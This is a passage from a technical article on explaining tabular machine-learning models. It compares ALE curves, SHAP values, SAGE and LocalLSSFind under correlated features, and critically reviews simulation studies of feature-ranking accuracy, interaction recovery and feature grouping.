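3. Average the differences between the two outputs in each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its average height is zero.

As the intervals get narrower, the curve for feature $j$ in a smooth model approaches

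$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z)=\int_{z_0}^{z}\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\,X_j=t\right]dt-c,$$

where $z_0$ is the lowest value and $c$ is the shift.

The second lender's score is income minus three times debt, and income and debt have a correlation of 0.9. Raising an applicant's income from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the score by 0.2 whatever the debt is, so the ALE curve rises by 1 for each unit of income, which is the correct direction for the model. But the average score at each income and the dependence plot for conditional SHAP both fall as income rises.

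ALE, partial dependence and marginal SHAP give curves of the same shape for any additive model. They can differ if correlated features interact. For the product $x_1x_2$, with standard normal features and a correlation of $r$, the partial dependence curve of $x_1$ is flat. The slope of the ALE curve is the average value of $x_2$ among rows with that $x_1$, which is $rx_1$, so the curve is

$$\tfrac r2\,(x_1^2-1).$$

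This is U-shaped when the correlation is positive. Rows with a high $x_1$ usually have a high $x_2$, and raising $x_1$ there usually raises the output. The marginal SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12(x_1x_2-r)$, and averaging it at each value of $x_1$ gives exactly the ALE curve. So in this case the ALE curve runs through the middle of the dots in the SHAP dependence plot, but only the scatter of the dots shows the interaction.

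ALE has the advantage that the model's output far from the data doesn't affect the curve. If two credit scores are almost always equal, changing the model's output at $(1,-2)$ can change the marginal SHAP values but not the ALE curves, as long as the intervals are narrow. However, ALE doesn't solve the problem of equally accurate models. In $3x_1-x_2$, a small increase in $x_2$ alone still lowers the output, so the ALE curve of $x_2$ falls, as its SHAP dependence plot does. Spadaccini and colleagues also object that ALE, like ordinary SHAP, lacks a measure of uncertainty, which makes it unsuitable for testing whether an effect is real.

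### Rankings and the choice of truth

The largest drop in accuracy comes from a simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, by Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and much stronger correlations between a few pairs. In both, the outcome was a linear combination of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted tree ensemble and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance.

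The study compared the ranking of the top ten features with that of the true coefficients, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Over 500 repetitions, the correlation was close to 1 when features were independent. When features were correlated, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were negative. For comparison, if the most important of ten features drops to last place and the others keep their order, the rank correlation is 0.45. In many runs, features that were truly among the three most important fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

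These figures show how unreliable a ranking from a single model can be, but they are weaker evidence against SHAP in particular. The range of 0.3 to 0.8 covers all four explanation methods, and the scores ignore the signs of the effects. The experiment also doesn't separate errors in the models from errors in the explanations.

In linear regression, a feature's average absolute marginal SHAP value is the size of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. With 50,000 rows, the regression should estimate the coefficients accurately unless the noise is very strong or some features are nearly redundant. If all the features have the same spread, marginal SHAP should then rank them almost correctly, even if they are correlated. A low score for this model would therefore need another explanation, such as nearly redundant features or a different version of SHAP.

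The true coefficients are also only one possible standard. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish four standards: whether the true function needs a feature at all, how much the feature improves predictions by itself, how much it adds once all the other features are known, and its Shapley share of the predictive power.

In one of their examples, the outcome is $ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent and standard normal. A third feature, $Q$, has no effect but is correlated with $Z$. With a correlation of 0.9, the four standards give:

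| Feature | Needed by the true function | Alone | After all the others | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | Yes | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| $W$ | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| $Q$ | No | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

The same SHAP ranking can pass by one standard and fail by another. Any credit for $Q$ is a mistake by the first standard, but $Q$ deserves more than half as much credit as $Z$ by the last, because $Q$ helps to predict the product when $W$ is known and $Z$ isn't.

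Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used these standards to compare six kinds of model. Two were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance that can make predictions for a new table without further training. The others were XGBoost, two other boosted tree libraries and Elastic Net. The researchers ran 50 repetitions of 48 scenarios, with 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs, and four kinds of true function. They didn't test Tree SHAP, because they wanted methods that work with every model. For the Shapley share they used SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's reduction in prediction error, and they gave it the true distribution of the features. The scores cover which features matter, how those features rank and their relative importance, but not the direction of their effects.

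In scenarios with 10 features and a true function made only of products, SAGE selected an average of 89% to 96% of the right features with the foundation models and boosted trees, but 36% with Elastic Net. Elastic Net is a linear model and can't represent a product, so most of that gap comes from the model's error. When the true function was linear, Elastic Net selected 97% of the right features.

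Even then, its average rank correlation was only 0.77. This ranking covers just four features, two of which are tied in the true ranking, so an estimate that breaks the tie can't score more than 0.95. SAGE also used only 128 rows to evaluate the model. The rank correlation can therefore be well below 1 even if the model is nearly perfect and the explanation measures the right quantity. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write the total error as the sum of error from the fitted model and error from estimating its importance values, but they don't measure the two separately.

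Other comparisons also depend on which importance values are taken as true. In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) simulated 200 features, three of which affected the outcome. One feature with no effect had a correlation of 0.7 with a relevant feature. By their definition, the true importance was 0.04 for the feature with no effect and 0.19 for the relevant one. Their estimates matched the true importances better than average absolute SHAP values did, but their method was designed to estimate those importances.

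Scoring each method against its own target is fairer, and Gnasso did this for marginal and conditional importance on the same simulated data. The 95% intervals for marginal importance contained the true value at least 90% of the time. For the two correlated features, the intervals for conditional importance again contained the true value too rarely, 77% and 70% of the time.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues used gene data to test how many of the true features each version of SHAP could find. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more true features than marginal SHAP, because it can compensate for the Lasso's error by crediting a true feature that the model dropped in favor of a near-copy. Marginal SHAP found more of them with Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated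 features, than with the Lasso.

### Interactions in single rows

*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026) tests whether SHAP can find the interactions that matter for a single row. The data have 20 independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the outcome is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both below 0.707, which is true for half of the rows, and 0 otherwise, plus noise. In other versions, three or four features interact, or there are two separate interactions. The researchers fitted random forests with 500 trees to 1,000 or 10,000 rows and explained 100 new rows.

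In this study, an interaction is present in a row only if the row meets all of that interaction's conditions. The score is the share of rows with at least one interaction present for which the ten highest-ranked feature sets include every interaction present.

Their own method, LocalLSSFind, counts which features occur together on paths through the trees, and whether each path takes the low or the high side of a split. A set of features ranks high if it is common both in the whole forest and on the paths that the row itself follows. These are the results across four noise levels:

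| True interactions | Training rows | LocalLSSFind | Tree SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1–0.8% |
| One pair | 10,000 | 100% | 0.1–0.5% |
| One group of three | 1,000 | 100% | 1.1–14.6% |
| One group of three | 10,000 | 100% | 2.6–21.4% |
| Two groups of four | 1,000 | 6.5–25.7% | 0% |
| Two groups of four | 10,000 | 59–79% | 0% |

The study scored LocalLSSFind on identifying both the right features and the low or high side of each, but scored Tree SHAP only on identifying the right features. It therefore doesn't test whether SHAP gets directions right.

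The definition of the truth favors LocalLSSFind. For the exact function with one pair, the whole SHAP interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is:

| Row | Share of rows | Outcome without noise | SHAP interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features below 0.707 | 50% | 1 | +0.086 |
| Only one below | 41% | 0 | −0.207 |
| Neither below | 9% | 0 | +0.5 |

Vuk and colleagues count the interaction as present only in rows that meet both conditions, where SHAP gives it the smallest value. SHAP gives it the largest value in rows that meet neither condition, because the two main effects alone would lower the prediction to −0.5 and the interaction brings it back to 0. LocalLSSFind looks for conditions that a row meets together, which is the study's definition of an interaction. The proof that LocalLSSFind works also assumes outcomes of this form and independent features, and Vuk and colleagues expect the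 method to do worse as correlations between features increase.

But the definition can't explain why Tree SHAP almost never found the pair. In the exact function, only $x_1$, $x_2$ and their interaction have nonzero values, and all three are positive in the rows that count, so the pair would rank in the top three by either absolute or signed value. If the candidates were all 1,350 sets of up to three of the 20 features, a random ranking would put the pair in the top ten 0.74% of the time. Tree SHAP's rate was only 0.2% with 1,000 training rows and equal amounts of signal and noise.

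It is also odd that Tree SHAP did better with three interacting features, because the exact three-way interaction in the rows that count is only about 0.009, roughly a tenth of the value for the pair, and should be harder to find. False interactions that the forest learned from noise could account for some of the misses. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies whether the Tree SHAP scores were ranked by absolute or signed value. The simulation code is public, but until other researchers use it to check the calculation, these rates are weak evidence of how often Tree SHAP misses real interactions.

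### Grouping correlated features

Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as socioeconomic status and credit behavior, and explaining the groups instead of individual features. One way is to add up the SHAP values in each group. Another is to treat each group as a single feature in the Shapley formula, as Miroshnikov and colleagues did with their two nearly interchangeable features.

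Adding up the SHAP values of a group's features can give a different answer from treating the group as one feature when an interaction among three or more features involves several groups. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with independent features that have mean 0, each SHAP value is 1/3, so the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 2/3. If the pair counts as one feature, it can only come before or after $x_3$, and the pair and $x_3$ get 1/2 each.

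Treating the group as one feature prevents the program from mixing values from different rows within a group. For two nearly identical credit scores, this method gives the correct direction for a change in both scores together, which is the only direction the data can establish.

Grouping features doesn't remove correlations between groups. With many correlated features, defining the groups can itself become a research task, as Cickovic and Serafino acknowledge. A group can also hide opposite effects. If the second lender puts income and debt in one group, an applicant with both at 1 gets a single attribution of −2. The applicant can't tell from this number that a higher income would raise the score and more debt would lower it.
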